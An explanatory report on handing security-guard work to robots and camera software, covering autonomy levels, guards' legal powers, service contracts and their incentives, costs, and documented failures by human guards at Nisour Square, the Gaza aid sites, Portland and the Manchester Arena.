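# Handing Security Work to Autonomous Machines Among Civilians: Failures, Supervision and Accountability

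## What guards do and which of their tasks machines now perform

A security guard protects property and the people on it for a paying client, such as a shop, school, landlord or public body. Many clients hire guards through a security provider, a company that supplies them under contract. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Security Guards and Gambling Surveillance Officers*, about 1.3 million people in the United States worked as guards in 2024, 59 per cent of them for guard, investigation or armoured-car firms, and their median wage was $38,370 a year.

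Some clients now give parts of this work to security robots, which are ground robots or drones that patrol, watch or speak to people for security purposes. Others buy only software that searches the images from cameras they already have. Most of these machines leave some tasks to a person, often a remote operator who watches through the machine's cameras and can steer it, speak through it or call for help. The amount left to people varies a lot, and press releases that call a machine "autonomous" don't reliably indicate how much that is.

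### The steps of the job

O*NET OnLine, the US government's database of occupations, lists a guard's tasks, which include locking gates, giving first aid and adjusting the boiler. The tasks that involve other people fall into six steps. A guard watches people, on foot or through cameras, and judges whether a stranger is a threat, a rule-breaker or neither. At an entrance, the guard admits people or refuses them. Elsewhere, the guard challenges them by asking what they are doing or warning them that they are breaking a rule. If words fail, the guard may intervene and, in O*NET's words, "apprehend or evict violators from premises, using force when necessary". The guard also reports, in a written log or by calling the police.

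Guards do much of this work at their own discretion. In O*NET's survey of the occupation, 68 per cent of respondents reported "a lot of freedom" to make decisions.

Machines have taken over some of these steps more than others. Usually the machine patrols and detects problems while people decide how to respond, as in a trial in Kuala Lumpur. On 19 June 2026 Soulsec, the company that manages security at the city's Terminal Bersepadu Selatan bus station, put a wheeled robot to work alongside its guards. In The Straits Times' *Robot security guard reports for duty at KL's bus terminal*, Soulsec's chairman, S. Shanmugamoorthy, said the robot patrols continuously while software searches its video for unattended bags, smokers, blocked paths and overcrowding. When the software finds one of these, it alerts a controller in a control room, who looks at the pictures and then speaks to the person through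 the robot's loudspeaker or sends the nearest guard.

Here the machine watches and makes a first, crude judgement. The software also flags people lying on the ground, who may need help or may pose a security problem. It detects both in the same way, so the controller still has to work out which it is and decide whether to send first aid or an order to move on.

When a robot challenges someone, a human operator usually supplies the words. But at Yuyuantan Park in Beijing, a patrol robot identifies smokers and plays them a preset reminder, as Global Times reported in *72 robot 'employees' deployed across 14 Beijing parks* (2026), apparently with no human involved. An electronic gate can also admit or refuse people by itself, though anyone it wrongly refuses will need a person to fix the mistake. Machines do much of the reporting, since they record and transmit on their own, but a human usually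 still decides whether to call the police. Almost everywhere, only humans intervene physically. *Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, found that robots that use force are rare even among police forces.

### Degrees of autonomy

Those three legal scholars define autonomy as the extent to which a robot can pursue a goal without human intervention, and they treat it as a spectrum. At one end, a person drives the robot remotely, perhaps with some help, such as collision-avoidance software. Further along is "supervisory control", in which a person sends the robot somewhere, monitors its progress and can override it. At the far end is "executive control", in which the operator sets a general goal and the robot carries it out. Some robots patrol this way unsupervised. The same robot can move along the spectrum from one task to the next.

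Undaunted Robotics, an Atlanta start-up, offers security robots that people mostly control remotely. Its founder, Bryan Dinner, told WSB-TV that the product is a "security robot that is controlled by humans", with staff who can see through the cameras on the property. GE Lofts, an Atlanta apartment complex, has two robot dogs, one inside the gate and one along the perimeter. FOX 5 Atlanta's *'It was pretty cool': Robotic dog chases intruder from Castleberry Hills apartments* calls the dogs autonomous, but also reports that a remote team checks alerts from the building's cameras at night and sends out a dog if something looks suspicious. The operator can then use the robot to talk to anyone there and, as Dinner told Hypepotamus, decide whether to contact local staff or the police.

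Spot, a four-legged robot from the American company Boston Dynamics, can patrol alone. When it detects a person on an off-hours patrol, it pauses, switches on its lights, takes ordinary and thermal pictures, triggers an alert and resumes its route, according to Boston Dynamics' *See Spot in action as it supports event security teams* (2026). Trained staff make the final review, and Spot has no part in what happens to the person next.

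Software can send security alerts automatically without a robot. Facewatch, a British company, adds facial recognition to a shop's camera system to pick out people whom someone has accused of shoplifting. The system automatically notifies the store of a match, according to *Ensuring Responsible Security in the Digital Age*, a study by the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), which oversees a human-rights code for security companies. These alerts may matter more to customers than a robot dog in the car park, because they reach someone who can act at once, and the first person to weigh the match may be a shop assistant.

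*Robot Dogs at the World Cup* (Batty, 2026) states that in most deployments "autonomous" means a machine can keep its balance, avoid obstacles or follow a planned route while people remain responsible for decisions. This seems accurate for the robots but less so for alert software, because the software makes the judgement that triggers everything that follows.

### What a guard may lawfully do

Much of a guard's work needs no special legal power. On private premises, the owner sets the rules and the guard enforces them, as Legal Aid WA's *Powers of security guards and bouncers* explains for Western Australia. A guard who turns a visitor away is using the owner's right to decide who comes in.

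The Security Industry Authority (SIA) licenses guards in Britain, but its licence gives them no additional power to detain or arrest anyone (SIA, 2025). They have only the power of citizen's arrest that section 24A of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 gives any member of the public, as the SIA explained in reply to questions about guards and shoplifters. A guard who uses force to detain someone could be prosecuted for assault unless the guard can show that the force was lawful in the circumstances.

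Security guards in California have narrower powers of arrest than police officers. The Orange County Sheriff's Department's *Private Person Arrests* (2024) treats a guard as a private person like any other. Under section 837 of the state's Penal Code, set out in the California Department of State Hospitals' *Private Persons Arrests* (2020), a private person may arrest someone for an offence committed or attempted in the arrester's presence. A private person may also arrest someone for a felony, a serious crime, committed out of sight, but only if the felony actually happened, whereas a police officer may arrest on suspicion of a felony that turns out never to have occurred.

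The California Attorney General concluded that a guard has no authority to issue a citation (an order to appear in court) to a suspected shoplifter under citizen's arrest, even if a police officer authorises it by telephone.

These limits matter when machines produce false positives, which are alerts about something harmless. If camera software mistakes an umbrella for a rifle, no felony has been committed. A police officer who arrests the umbrella's owner may still have acted lawfully, but a guard who relies on section 837 has no legal basis for the arrest. (Many American states separately give shops a limited right to hold suspected shoplifters.) The presence rule is also hard to apply to remote guarding, where the only human witness may be watching a screen miles away.

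### Where the machines are

Wheeled robots suit pavements, car parks and stations. *Brace Yourself, Robot Cops May Be Coming to a Police Force* (Becher, 2025) describes the K5, made by the Californian company Knightscope. It is five feet tall, weighs 420 pounds and can patrol for up to 24 hours while scanning number plates and streaming video to a command centre. Singapore's police have a smaller robot, Xavier, which alerts officers when it detects illegal parking or smoking in restricted zones.

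Robot dogs, which can climb stairs, appeared before a large public at the 2026 football World Cup. Hyundai Motor, FIFA's robotics partner, announced four Spot robots for the broadcast centre in Dallas and the New York–New Jersey stadium. The Mexican city of Guadalupe, whose stadium was to host four matches, bought four dogs of another make for 2.5 million pesos ($145,000). Arab News' *Robot dogs to help Mexican police at 2026 World Cup* describes a demonstration in which one of the Guadalupe dogs met an armed man and ordered him through a loudspeaker to drop his gun, while police officers walked behind it. The dogs carry no weapons, according to heise online's *FIFA World Cup 2026*.

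Chacao, a wealthy municipality in Caracas, introduced two robot dogs in March 2026 to patrol its plazas, mostly at night. The dogs are to send live images to the municipal command centre, and officials want them to detect suspicious movement and monitor number plates (Euronews, *Venezuela deploys robotic dogs for patrols in Caracas*, 2026). Technology companies use similar machines to guard the data centres that run AI systems (Fortune, 2026). In South Africa, the security company Fidelity Services Group sends drones to alarms at homes and businesses. Some schools use software that searches their camera feeds for guns.

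The best-known figure on adoption comes from ICoCA, which found that 100 per cent of its member and affiliate companies advertised at least one technology-based service in 2024, up from 68.5 per cent in 2022. The count is based on company websites and includes vehicle-tracking apps and remotely monitored cameras as well as robots, so it does not measure the use of robots alone. The membership also grew from 92 companies to 154 over that period, so part of the rise may come from newcomers that already offered such services. Adoption is also uneven, because guards often work in remote places with little electricity or phone reception, and many clients will not pay extra for technology.

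### The case for machines, and the worry about them

The people who sell and buy these machines give three main reasons for them, and the first is cost. Dinner, speaking as a seller, told 97.1 The River that Undaunted offers a cheaper and more effective way to secure a property. Rough arithmetic shows why this appeals to clients. Staffing one post day and night takes 168 hours a week, slightly more than four full-time guards, and costs about $161,000 a year in wages at the US median. The Kuala Lumpur robot costs about RM150,000 (S$46,900), and Guadalupe paid roughly $36,000 for each robot dog.

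This comparison understates the robot's cost by leaving out maintenance and, more importantly, the operator. If every robot needs one person watching it all the time, the client is still paying for a person. The large savings come when one operator covers many robots or when nobody watches continuously, so the financial case for the machines gets stronger as people supervise them less.

Providers also struggle to find staff. Shanmugamoorthy cites labour shortages and the rising cost of foreign workers in Malaysia. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects almost no growth in the occupation between 2024 and 2034, but it still expects about 162,300 openings a year for guards and gambling surveillance officers together, mostly to replace people who leave. The Bureau adds that AI cameras may limit some of these jobs.

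Safety is another reason to use machines. Guadalupe bought its robot dogs after two of its police officers died on patrol, according to Gulf News' *Advanced robots are supporting safety operations at FIFA World Cup venues*, and the city's mayor said they were meant to protect officers in the first moments of an intervention. This argument is persuasive where the danger is real, as with an armed man or a suspicious package, but it is much weaker for a robot that tells people to put out their cigarettes.

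However, giving guards' work to machines may leave power over people without adequate supervision. Guards decide who may enter, who has to explain themselves and who has to leave, and a machine can do parts of this with fewer trained people supervising it. ICoCA warns that remote surveillance can make security staff morally detached and less empathetic, and that people may find it unsettling or even humiliating to have a robot deal with them. Replacing guards also removes people whose knowledge of a place and its residents helps to calm disputes. ICoCA draws on interviews and workshops with more than 50 experts, companies and civil society groups, so these are informed concerns rather than measured effects. It also notes that some technology, such as body cameras, can make guards more accountable.

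Batty wants organisers to publish what their systems do, who operates them, what data they collect and how people can challenge mistakes. Batty also warns against quietly adding facial recognition to machines brought in for crowd safety. At the World Cup, for example, claims spread that the Spots were scanning faces, and Boston Dynamics replied that the robots at the venues had no facial recognition. The robot in the Kuala Lumpur bus station does have it, and passengers have no obvious way to tell.

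## How contracts pass security work from client to guard or machine

The people a guard or robot deals with have usually not signed any contract. A contract between the client and a security provider sets the terms of the work, often together with further contracts. These contracts determine who watches the machine, who calls the police and who pays if someone gets hurt, but they have large gaps.

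### From the client to the police

In the simplest case, a client hires a guard company, which recruits, trains and supervises the guards. Renting a robot brings in more companies. Allied Universal, a large American guard company, rents out robots under its standard *Robot Machine-as-a-Service (RMaaS) Terms* (2019). It distributes machines that other firms, its "Technical Providers", build and service. If its agreement with one of those firms ends, Allied Universal has no duty to keep the client's robot running. It publishes separate terms for robots, human monitoring and a remote operations centre.

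Cobalt AI, which supplies indoor robots and people to monitor them, covers more of the chain in one contract. Under the company's *Customer Terms of Service* (2024), a robot that detects an open door or an unauthorised person alerts a remote operator, called a Specialist. The Specialist studies the footage, may steer the robot closer, and decides whether the alert matters. If it does, the Specialist phones a contact at the client. That contact may decide not to call the emergency services, and Cobalt can rely on that decision. If someone does call the police, officers arrive knowing little more than the caller told them.

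Each of these calls can make it less clear who is responsible. Cobalt accepts no liability for false alarms or the police response, and it warns that it may be unable to call off responders it has summoned. The client's contact acts on a description from someone looking at a screen. If officers then hurt an innocent person, everyone involved can blame someone else's decision.

Something similar happened at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, in October 2025. The school district uses Omnilert, software that searches camera images for guns. According to The Baltimore Banner, the software sent an alert at 7:04 p.m. about Taki Allen, a student holding a bag of Doritos. District safety staff looked at the images and correctly cancelled the alert within about two minutes. The principal, who had opened the alert on a phone, missed the cancellation and at 7:17 told the police officer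 assigned to the school. Because it was after hours, that officer called the local precinct, and police arrived at 7:23 and drew their guns on Allen.

ICoCA warns that legal responsibility can become diluted when states outsource security work. Its code treats a technology company that provides security services as a security provider, whatever the company calls itself, and bars members from using a contract as an excuse for breaking the code. These rules apply only to companies that have joined ICoCA.

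### What the contracts measure

Cobalt's Specialists aim to respond within 30 seconds to a serious event, such as a forced entry or a visible firearm, and within 30 minutes to a minor one, such as a blocked path. If a robot breaks down, Cobalt promises to reply within an hour and to send a technician if the fault lasts more than a business day. If it misses these repair deadlines, it credits the client a day's fee, up to ten days a month, but it gives no such credit when a Specialist responds late.

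Knightscope's *Machine-as-a-Service Subscription Agreement* is similar. The customer gets a credit if the robot is offline for 48 hours in a row and Knightscope has no replacement. The subscription covers the machine and the software for viewing its cameras, but lists no monitoring by Knightscope's staff.

Cobalt's standard terms mostly leave out judgement, courtesy and restraint. The company promises background checks, training for its Specialists, work of a professional standard and no discrimination. But the terms don't specify training hours or limit how many robots one Specialist may watch. They also don't cover how to address a stranger or when to leave someone alone. A client could negotiate such clauses, though they would be hard to write.

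Prison contracts show that it is much harder to specify in advance when a guard may use force than how many meals a prison must serve. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, compared American prison standards on the two subjects. The food standards covered the number of meals, the calories and the time between meals. The standards on force allowed guards to use it only as a last resort, for purposes such as self-defence or preventing escapes, and never as punishment. A 1990 contract for a private prison in Tennessee let guards use non-deadly force to enforce the prison's rules and orders, which the three economists call "a weak restriction indeed".

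### Why a fixed price rewards cutting corners

Hart and colleagues built a model of what happens when a contract leaves out part of what the buyer cares about. A government pays a manager a fixed price, P0, for a basic service. The manager can then put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. The benefit to society, B, and the cost to the manager, C, become:

B = B0 − b(e) + β(i)

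C = C0 − c(e)

Here c(e) is the money saved by cutting costs, b(e) is the quality lost as a result, and β(i) is the value of quality improvements minus their cost. Economists call such a contract incomplete because both sides can see the lost quality but neither can prove it to a court, so they can't write an enforceable penalty for it.

Each unit of cost-cutting effort costs the manager 1. One more unit saves c′(e) but loses quality worth b′(e), so the best level of effort for society is where c′(e) − b′(e) = 1. A private contractor keeps the savings and doesn't bear the lost quality, so it continues until c′(e) = 1. Because each extra unit of effort saves less than the one before, the contractor cuts costs more than is best for society.

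The contractor also does too little to improve quality. The government must agree to pay for any improvement, and the model assumes that the two sides split the gain equally. The contractor therefore stops investing where ½β′(i) = 1, while the best level for society is where β′(i) = 1.

Contracting out can still make sense, because public employment has its own drawback. A public employee needs the government's approval to cut costs and so takes the lost quality into account, but gets only part of the reward for any good idea and so tends to produce too few. In the model, private provision always costs less, while quality may be better or worse. Private firms are well suited to rubbish collection, where poor staff do little damage, but much less suited to running prisons. This is especially true of maximum-security prisons, where guards rely on the threat of force and are more likely to misuse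 it if they are undertrained.

Hart and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is thin. A private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries in 15 months, compared with 21 and 51 at two public prisons, but the prisons may have recorded injuries differently. The paper also describes ESMOR, a company that ran an immigration detention centre in New Jersey after underbidding a rival, partly by assuming lower wages. The contract specified what kinds of workers to hire, but loosely enough that ESMOR could hire people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses, and ESMOR broke the training requirements outright. Investigators implicated guards in physically abusing detainees, and when a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The immigration service had not done all it could to enforce the contract, so better drafting would have solved only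 part of the problem.

An invented example shows the incentive. A guard firm paid a fixed price can save $1,000 per guard a year by cutting training. The cut raises the yearly chance that a guard causes a $100,000 injury from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. The expected harm to society therefore rises from $1,000 to $3,000 per guard, an increase of twice what the firm saves.

If the firm bears a share s of the harm, it gains 1,000 − 2,000s dollars per guard from the cut. A firm that bears none of the harm gains $1,000, and one that bears a quarter gains $500. The firm breaks even at half and loses money only above that. If one injured person in three recovers full damages and the rest get nothing, a firm with 300 guards would gain $100,000 a year from the cut, which would also cause six extra injuries.

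This case is worse than the ones the published model covers, because Hart and colleagues assume that the damage from a cost cut never exceeds the savings. They mention failing to train prison guards as a possible exception.

Contracts can lower s further. Under Allied Universal's robot terms, the client must cover claims against Allied Universal and the robot's makers for injury or death, unless the loss is due solely to Allied Universal's gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If the client can pay and the courts uphold the clause, ordinary carelessness costs the provider almost nothing. The client has a strong reason to care about safety, but it doesn't write the software or train the people who operate it. Knightscope's agreement seems better designed in this respect because each side covers the injuries it directly causes, though they could still dispute who caused an injury.

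The model also assumes that the client cares about everyone affected. A shop may care about customers who might come back and much less about a man its guards have thrown out. A government client doesn't guarantee such care either, since the US State Department was Blackwater's client when the company's guards killed civilians in Baghdad in 2007. Competition helps when buyers can judge quality and go elsewhere, but the man thrown out of the shop didn't hire the guards and can't switch to another security company.

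### When the guard is a leased machine

Much of this also applies to robots. Clients pay a fixed subscription price, and a supplier that also provides the operators saves money by giving each operator more robots to watch. The supplier usually keeps what Hart and colleagues call residual control, the right to decide whatever the contract doesn't cover. Knightscope, for example, still owns the robots its clients use. Allied Universal and its suppliers may change the service without notice, as long as they let the client leave if a change materially degrades it. But a client might never notice a change that made the software slower to flag someone lying on the ground.

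Other parts of the model fit robots less well. A guard firm has to pay to train every new recruit, whereas a robot company can fix a software fault once for its whole fleet. That makes quality cheaper per machine, but a bad update also affects every site that receives it.

Machines could also make contracts more complete, because they record much of what they do. A client could in principle pay according to the number of false positives, or the share of alerts that a person looked at within a minute. But the supplier often controls the records. Knightscope owns all the data its robots generate, apart from recordings and incident reports, and gives the customer no access to the data it owns. It may delete the recordings after two weeks. A client may therefore never see the records that would let it prove poor quality.

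Hart and colleagues thought that private firms should make weapons because a government can specify how a weapon must perform and then test it. Some robot work can also be specified and tested. For example, San Antonio's airport wanted a robot to check doors whose alarms had gone off, tried one for a month and decided not to lease it. It would be much harder to test whether a machine and its operator treat a confused traveller decently.

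### What a lease price leaves out

San Antonio's city council had approved that lease 7–3, according to KSAT's *San Antonio airport to get 420 pound ‘autonomous security robot’* (2024). The contract was worth $109,000 over five years, starting with one year at $21,000. According to the San Antonio Report, council members had first separated it from a larger package of contracts to question airport officials about it.

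A robot leased for $21,000 a year would cost about $2.40 an hour if it ran around the clock. American guards earn about $40,000 a year on average, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, or roughly $19 an hour for full-time work. Clients pay more than that for a guard, because the provider adds overheads and profit to the wage. But the robot's lease price, like the prices in Kuala Lumpur and Guadalupe, excludes the cost of the operator.

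If operators earned the same as guards, staffing one post day and night would cost $161,000 a year, nearly eight times the San Antonio lease. Each operator would have to watch about eight robots to bring the cost of supervision per robot down to that of the lease.

New York had a similar experience in 2023, when it leased a Knightscope robot for the Times Square subway station. Mayor Eric Adams boasted at the unveiling that it cost $9 an hour, NBC New York reported. Gothamist's *There's a new sheriff in Times Square … and it's an NYPD robot* adds that two police officers escorted it on its shift from midnight to 6 a.m. Police officers earn about twice as much as guards, so the escort probably cost at least $75 an hour in wages. The $9 figure excluded that cost entirely, though a trial does need more supervision than an established service.

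Repairs can cost extra too. Knightscope's *Machine-as-a-Service Subscription Pricing Considerations* excludes maintenance on nights, weekends and national holidays from the basic subscription. Coverage for those times costs $1,500 a month per site, plus $150 an hour for each technician, and includes setting the robot upright after an incident. The monthly fee alone comes to $18,000 a year, nearly as much as the San Antonio lease, and covers the hours when a night patrol would be working.

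Baltimore County's contract with Omnilert costs $2.6 million over three years and covers 9,500 cameras, or about $91 per camera a year. The same money would pay about 22 guards, who could not watch that many screens, so the software is a very cheap way to search video.

But the district's own staff review the software's alerts, and the contract price doesn't include their time. They have received thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1 per cent of which required a call to the police. The district also took on training the people who respond, because it bought software instead of a guarding service. Maryland's education inspector general heard that administrators had received training in person before the system went live, but could not confirm it because nobody produced attendance logs.

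## How poor training and absent supervision lead human guards to harm people

Companies that supply human guards have also neglected training and supervision, sometimes with fatal results. Four cases are unusually well documented: the Nisour Square shootings in Baghdad, the shootings that two guards alleged at aid sites in Gaza, the killing of Freddy Nelson in Portland, Oregon, and the bombing of the Manchester Arena. The guards used too much force in the first three cases, or witnesses say they did, and did too little at Manchester.

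In each case it helps to ask who vetted and supervised the guards, what training they had, what rules they worked under and what happened to those who broke them.

### Nisour Square

On 16 September 2007, guards from the American security company Blackwater opened fire in Nisour Square, Baghdad. They killed 17 civilians and injured 20 others, according to TIME. Blackwater was in Iraq to protect American diplomats under a State Department contract worth more than $1 billion. A US jury convicted four of the guards in 2014, and President Donald Trump pardoned them in 2020.

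Risen (2014), in *Before Shooting in Iraq, a Warning on Blackwater*, used internal documents to show that the State Department had begun investigating the company's work in Iraq only weeks before the shooting. The chief investigator, Jean Richter, was looking into problems including understaffed protection teams, guards whose weapons qualifications had lapsed, and billing fraud, according to *Blackwater and the “Subservient” State Department* by the Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog group. When Richter raised these problems with Daniel Carroll, Blackwater's manager in Iraq, Carroll replied that he could kill Richter and that nobody "could or would do anything about it". Richter's colleague Donald Thomas witnessed the threat and later confirmed it, Common Dreams (2014) reports.

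The American embassy sided with the company. Officials accused the two investigators of disrupting the embassy's relationship with Blackwater and ordered them to leave Iraq, which ended the inquiry. On 31 August Richter wrote to the State Department that the managers meant to monitor the contract had become "subservient to the contractors themselves". The Nisour Square shootings came 16 days later. Richter's superiors took no action against Blackwater or Carroll, according to POGO, and the department renewed the contract the following year. The department declined to comment on Risen's report. A spokesman for Erik Prince, Blackwater's founder, said that nobody had told Prince about the matter.

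*Additional Information about Blackwater USA* (2007), a memorandum written two weeks after the shootings by the majority staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, gives the best evidence of how often the guards fired. Blackwater's own reports listed 195 incidents between January 2005 and 12 September 2007 in which its guards fired their weapons, about 1.4 a week. The contract allowed only defensive force, to prevent "imminent and grave danger". The guards fired first in 163 of the incidents, or 84 per cent.

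Firing first did not necessarily break the rules. The driver of a car bomb doesn't shoot at anyone, so a guard who waited for a shot would wait too long. Finding out whether the guards had been right meant checking whom they had hit, but they usually fired from moving vehicles and drove on, so the 16 Iraqi casualties in their reports are a minimum. In June 2005, for example, Blackwater guards in the city of Al-Hillah killed a father of six who, according to his brothers, was just standing at the side of the street. The guards didn't report the shooting and tried to cover it up. The State Department asked Blackwater to pay the family $5,000.

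John Negroponte, the deputy secretary of state, told the Senate that managers reviewed every incident in which Blackwater's guards fired their weapons. The House committee's staff found no sign of such reviews in the documents they had, and the only punishment they found was dismissal. Blackwater had dismissed 122 people, two of them mainly for shooting inappropriately at Iraqis and four for embarrassing the company in public. The dismissals don't seem to have made the other guards more careful. Blackwater's guards fired their weapons in 77 incidents in 2005, 61 in 2006 and 57 in the first eight and a half months of 2007, a faster pace than in either earlier year.

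One of the dismissed men was a Blackwater armourer who, while drunk on Christmas Eve 2006, shot dead a guard who worked for Iraq's vice-president. Blackwater flew him out of the country within 36 hours, with the State Department's knowledge. The embassy's acting head suggested paying the victim's family $250,000, but another official objected that such a sum might lead Iraqis to "try to get killed", and the department and Blackwater settled on $15,000. The armourer soon found work with another security contractor because the killing did not appear in his personnel records, POGO reports, citing CNN.

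At Blackwater, supervision and accountability failed much more clearly than training did. The State Department depended on the company to move its diplomats around Baghdad, and its officials were reluctant to upset it. Some guards may have let their weapons qualifications lapse, as Richter suspected. But Blackwater had started out training soldiers and police, and it charged the government $1,222 a day for each guard, so low pay and lack of skill don't explain much of the harm its guards did.

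### The Gaza aid sites

The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, an aid organisation with American and Israeli backing, began handing out food in Gaza in May 2025. An American subcontractor, UG Solutions, hired armed guards for its sites, and another company, Safe Reach Solutions, handled logistics. Two UG Solutions contractors told the Associated Press anonymously that colleagues used live ammunition, stun grenades and pepper spray at nearly every site, even when nobody threatened them (Dom, *US contractors claim colleagues fired live rounds at Palestinians seeking aid in Gaza*).

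According to the two men, UG Solutions recruited some guards by email only days before the work in Gaza started, and many of the guards had no combat experience or proper training. They said nobody tested whether the guards could handle a gun safely, and some guards had no chance to "zero" their weapons, which means adjusting the sights so that bullets land where the shooter aims. A guard whose weapon has not been zeroed may hit someone in a crowd when he means to fire over it.

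The guards also started without rules of engagement, which set out when they could use force. The two men said that SRS supplied the rules three days after the first distribution. The draft rules were fairly strict, allowing deadly force only when absolutely necessary, and non-lethal weapons against unarmed people only in extreme situations and only if they were physically violent.

The foundation denied that anyone had fired on civilians at its sites. It said it had investigated, using time-stamped video and sworn statements, and found the AP's claims categorically false. It said the gunfire in the AP's video came from Israeli soldiers outside the site who were not aiming at people. UG Solutions said its recruitment included background checks, expert screening and weapons proficiency. SRS said its sites were secure and people could collect aid safely.

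The strongest evidence concerns the heavy use of non-lethal weapons. Internal messages show that guards used 37 stun grenades, 60 cans of pepper spray and 22 rubber-and-smoke projectiles at a single aid distribution in June. According to an internal SRS report, people seeking aid were injured at a third of the distributions over two weeks that month, though crowd crushes could have caused some of the injuries.

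The evidence that guards shot people is weaker. The AP authenticated a video in which, after a burst of gunfire, someone says "I think you hit one" and others cheer. The video doesn't show who fired or at whom. The contractor who filmed it said his colleagues were shooting towards people who had collected their food and were leaving, and that he saw a man fall about 55 metres away. Israel bars international journalists from reporting inside Gaza, so both accounts are hard to check. Palestinians have also described Israeli troops firing on crowds on the way to the sites, and hospital sources say hundreds of people died or were wounded at or near the sites, but these accounts concern soldiers and don't show what the guards did. The Israeli military says it fired only warning shots.

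If the two contractors are right, vetting, training and rules all failed because the sites opened before the guards were ready. These claims should be easier to check than those about the shootings, because a company that tests its guards' marksmanship or issues its rules on time normally has dated records of doing so.

### The killing of Freddy Nelson

The Delta Park Center is a shopping plaza in Portland owned by the property company TMT Development. During the pandemic, long queues formed there outside BottleDrop, a depot where people return empty bottles and cans for cash. In spring 2020, TMT asked its security provider, Cornerstone Security Group, to control the queues with armed guards.

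On 29 May 2021 a Cornerstone guard, Logan Gimbel, shot Freddy Nelson four times through the windscreen of his parked truck. Nelson, 49, collected old pallets at the plaza and was a regular at the depot. Ellis (2021), in *Guard hired to protect Portland businesses wasn’t firearm certified when he killed man*, reconstructed the shooting from witnesses, state records and the family's lawyer. According to the lawyer, Gimbel told Nelson to put his hands behind his back, but Nelson got into the truck. Gimbel pepper-sprayed Nelson and his wife through a window, then moved in front of the truck and fired.

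One of Cornerstone's owners told the state regulator that Gimbel fired in self-defence because Nelson seemed about to run him over. One witness said the truck never left its parking space. Another said it moved at most three inches and a security car was blocking its way.

In May 2023 a jury found Gimbel guilty of second-degree murder, according to the Multnomah County District Attorney's *DA Mike Schmidt Announces Guilty Verdict* (2023). The jury also convicted him of two counts of unlawfully using mace. The judge sentenced him to life in prison, with the possibility of parole after 25 years.

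Gimbel was licensed as a security guard but not to carry a gun at work. He had taken the training for armed guards around September 2020, but the state never received his application. He said it must have got lost in the post and that he forgot to follow up. Cornerstone, which advertised that it supplied only armed guards, let him work with a gun for months. Two former guards told Ellis that a manager could have checked his licence by typing his name into a state database. After the killing, one of the owners told the regulator that two more of his guards were working without the right licence.

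Gimbel's missing licence is evidence of how little Cornerstone supervised its staff, but having one might not have prevented the killing. He had taken the course, and the state might well have approved him if his application had arrived. He would then have been in the same car park with the same gun and the same training.

Three former guards said that Cornerstone taught them nothing about calming people down, and assumed that recruits from the army or police already knew how. Andrew Grabhorn, a former supervisor, blamed the killing on ego and an aggressive culture set by the company's leaders. Former employees may hold grudges, but customers in the bottle queue also described the guards as callous.

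TMT and the state had both received warnings. Jules Bailey, an executive at the co-operative that runs the depot, opposed the armed guards from the start and predicted "an unintentionally violent confrontation". In May 2020 he complained to the regulator that two guards had followed a man into the depot and marched him out by the arms. The regulator found the complaint unsubstantiated, noting that the man had been masturbating outside and was not a customer. The co-operative stopped paying for its guard, but TMT kept Cornerstone on, and the guards continued to manage the queue. Neither the people who ran the depot nor those who queued there could remove the guards, although they were best placed to judge them.

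Nelson's family sued. According to the Portland television station KGW, the jury awarded $20 million in damages and assigned 80 per cent of the negligence to TMT, the client, 10 per cent to Lowe's, the hardware chain in whose car park Nelson died, and 10 per cent to Nelson himself. The jury also found that Cornerstone and Gimbel had been reckless. By the time of Ellis's report, TMT had replaced Cornerstone with another company, whose guards were all armed.

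### The Manchester Arena

Guards can also do harm by failing to act. On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people as the audience left an Ariana Grande concert at the Manchester Arena. He had been waiting for almost an hour in the City Room, a public foyer outside the arena doors. He sat on a mezzanine, in a spot the security cameras didn't cover, with a backpack that weighed more than 30 kilograms. SMG, which ran the arena, had hired the company Showsec to provide security at the concert.

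The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2021), led by the retired judge Sir John Saunders, reconstructed the guards' actions almost minute by minute. Christopher Wild, who had come to pick up his partner's daughter, noticed the bomber at 22:12 and thought he was hiding. Wild asked him what was in his bag, got no real answer and began to worry that it was a bomb. At 22:15 he told Mohammed Agha, a 19-year-old Showsec guard standing by a set of doors. Agha said he already knew about the man, and Wild felt "fobbed off".

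Agha knew he should pass the warning on, but he had no radio and had orders not to leave the doors. A senior supervisor was less than 30 metres away. Agha tried to get his attention, but the Inquiry judged the effort inadequate. At 22:22 he called over Kyle Lawler, an 18-year-old colleague who did have a radio. Lawler looked at the man and thought something was wrong, but he was afraid that people would call him a racist and that he would get into trouble if he was mistaken. He tried the radio, couldn't get through because someone else was talking, and went back to his own post. The bomb went off at 22:31.

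Both guards held the licence their positions required, and both had taken Showsec's online course on terrorism. The course should have taken about 45 minutes, and staff could do it in their own time on their own devices. The Inquiry obtained records for ten employees and concluded that four had gone through the course too fast to understand it. Agha admitted that he hadn't watched any of the videos. Showsec had added a test in December 2016 but did not require existing staff to take it. It was Agha's first time at those doors, and nobody had explained to him that he could leave them more freely than he could leave an ordinary fire exit.

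The rules were unclear too. SMG gave Showsec a sheet that called for a check of the "entire City Room area" before the audience came out. SMG's managers assumed this included the mezzanine, but most of Showsec's staff thought their job ended at the stairs. Two managers, one from each company, had reviewed the sheet together in 2015 without discovering the disagreement. On the night, the Showsec supervisor who made the check between 22:09 and 22:18 glanced at the stairs but did not go up them.

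Nobody was reliably watching the cameras either. The arena had two control rooms. An operator in one believed that staff in the other watched the screens throughout a concert, but those staff mostly used the cameras to manage the crowd. The operator's other duties took him out of his room for a few minutes while the bomber was on the mezzanine. SMG had turned down requests from senior staff for camera training because the law didn't require it. The British Transport Police had ordered at least one officer to be in the City Room from about 22:00, but none was there.

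The Inquiry thought the bomber would probably have set off his device even if someone had confronted him. But staff could have closed the doors to the City Room and sent the audience out another way, probably within five minutes and very likely within ten. Eleven of the people who died came through those doors after 22:30. If Agha had got the warning to his supervisor at 22:15, there would have been time to act. JURIST's *Public inquiry concludes Britain security services could have prevented 2017 Manchester Arena attack* (2023) reports that the Inquiry's final volume also found that the security service MI5 had missed an opportunity that might have prevented the attack.

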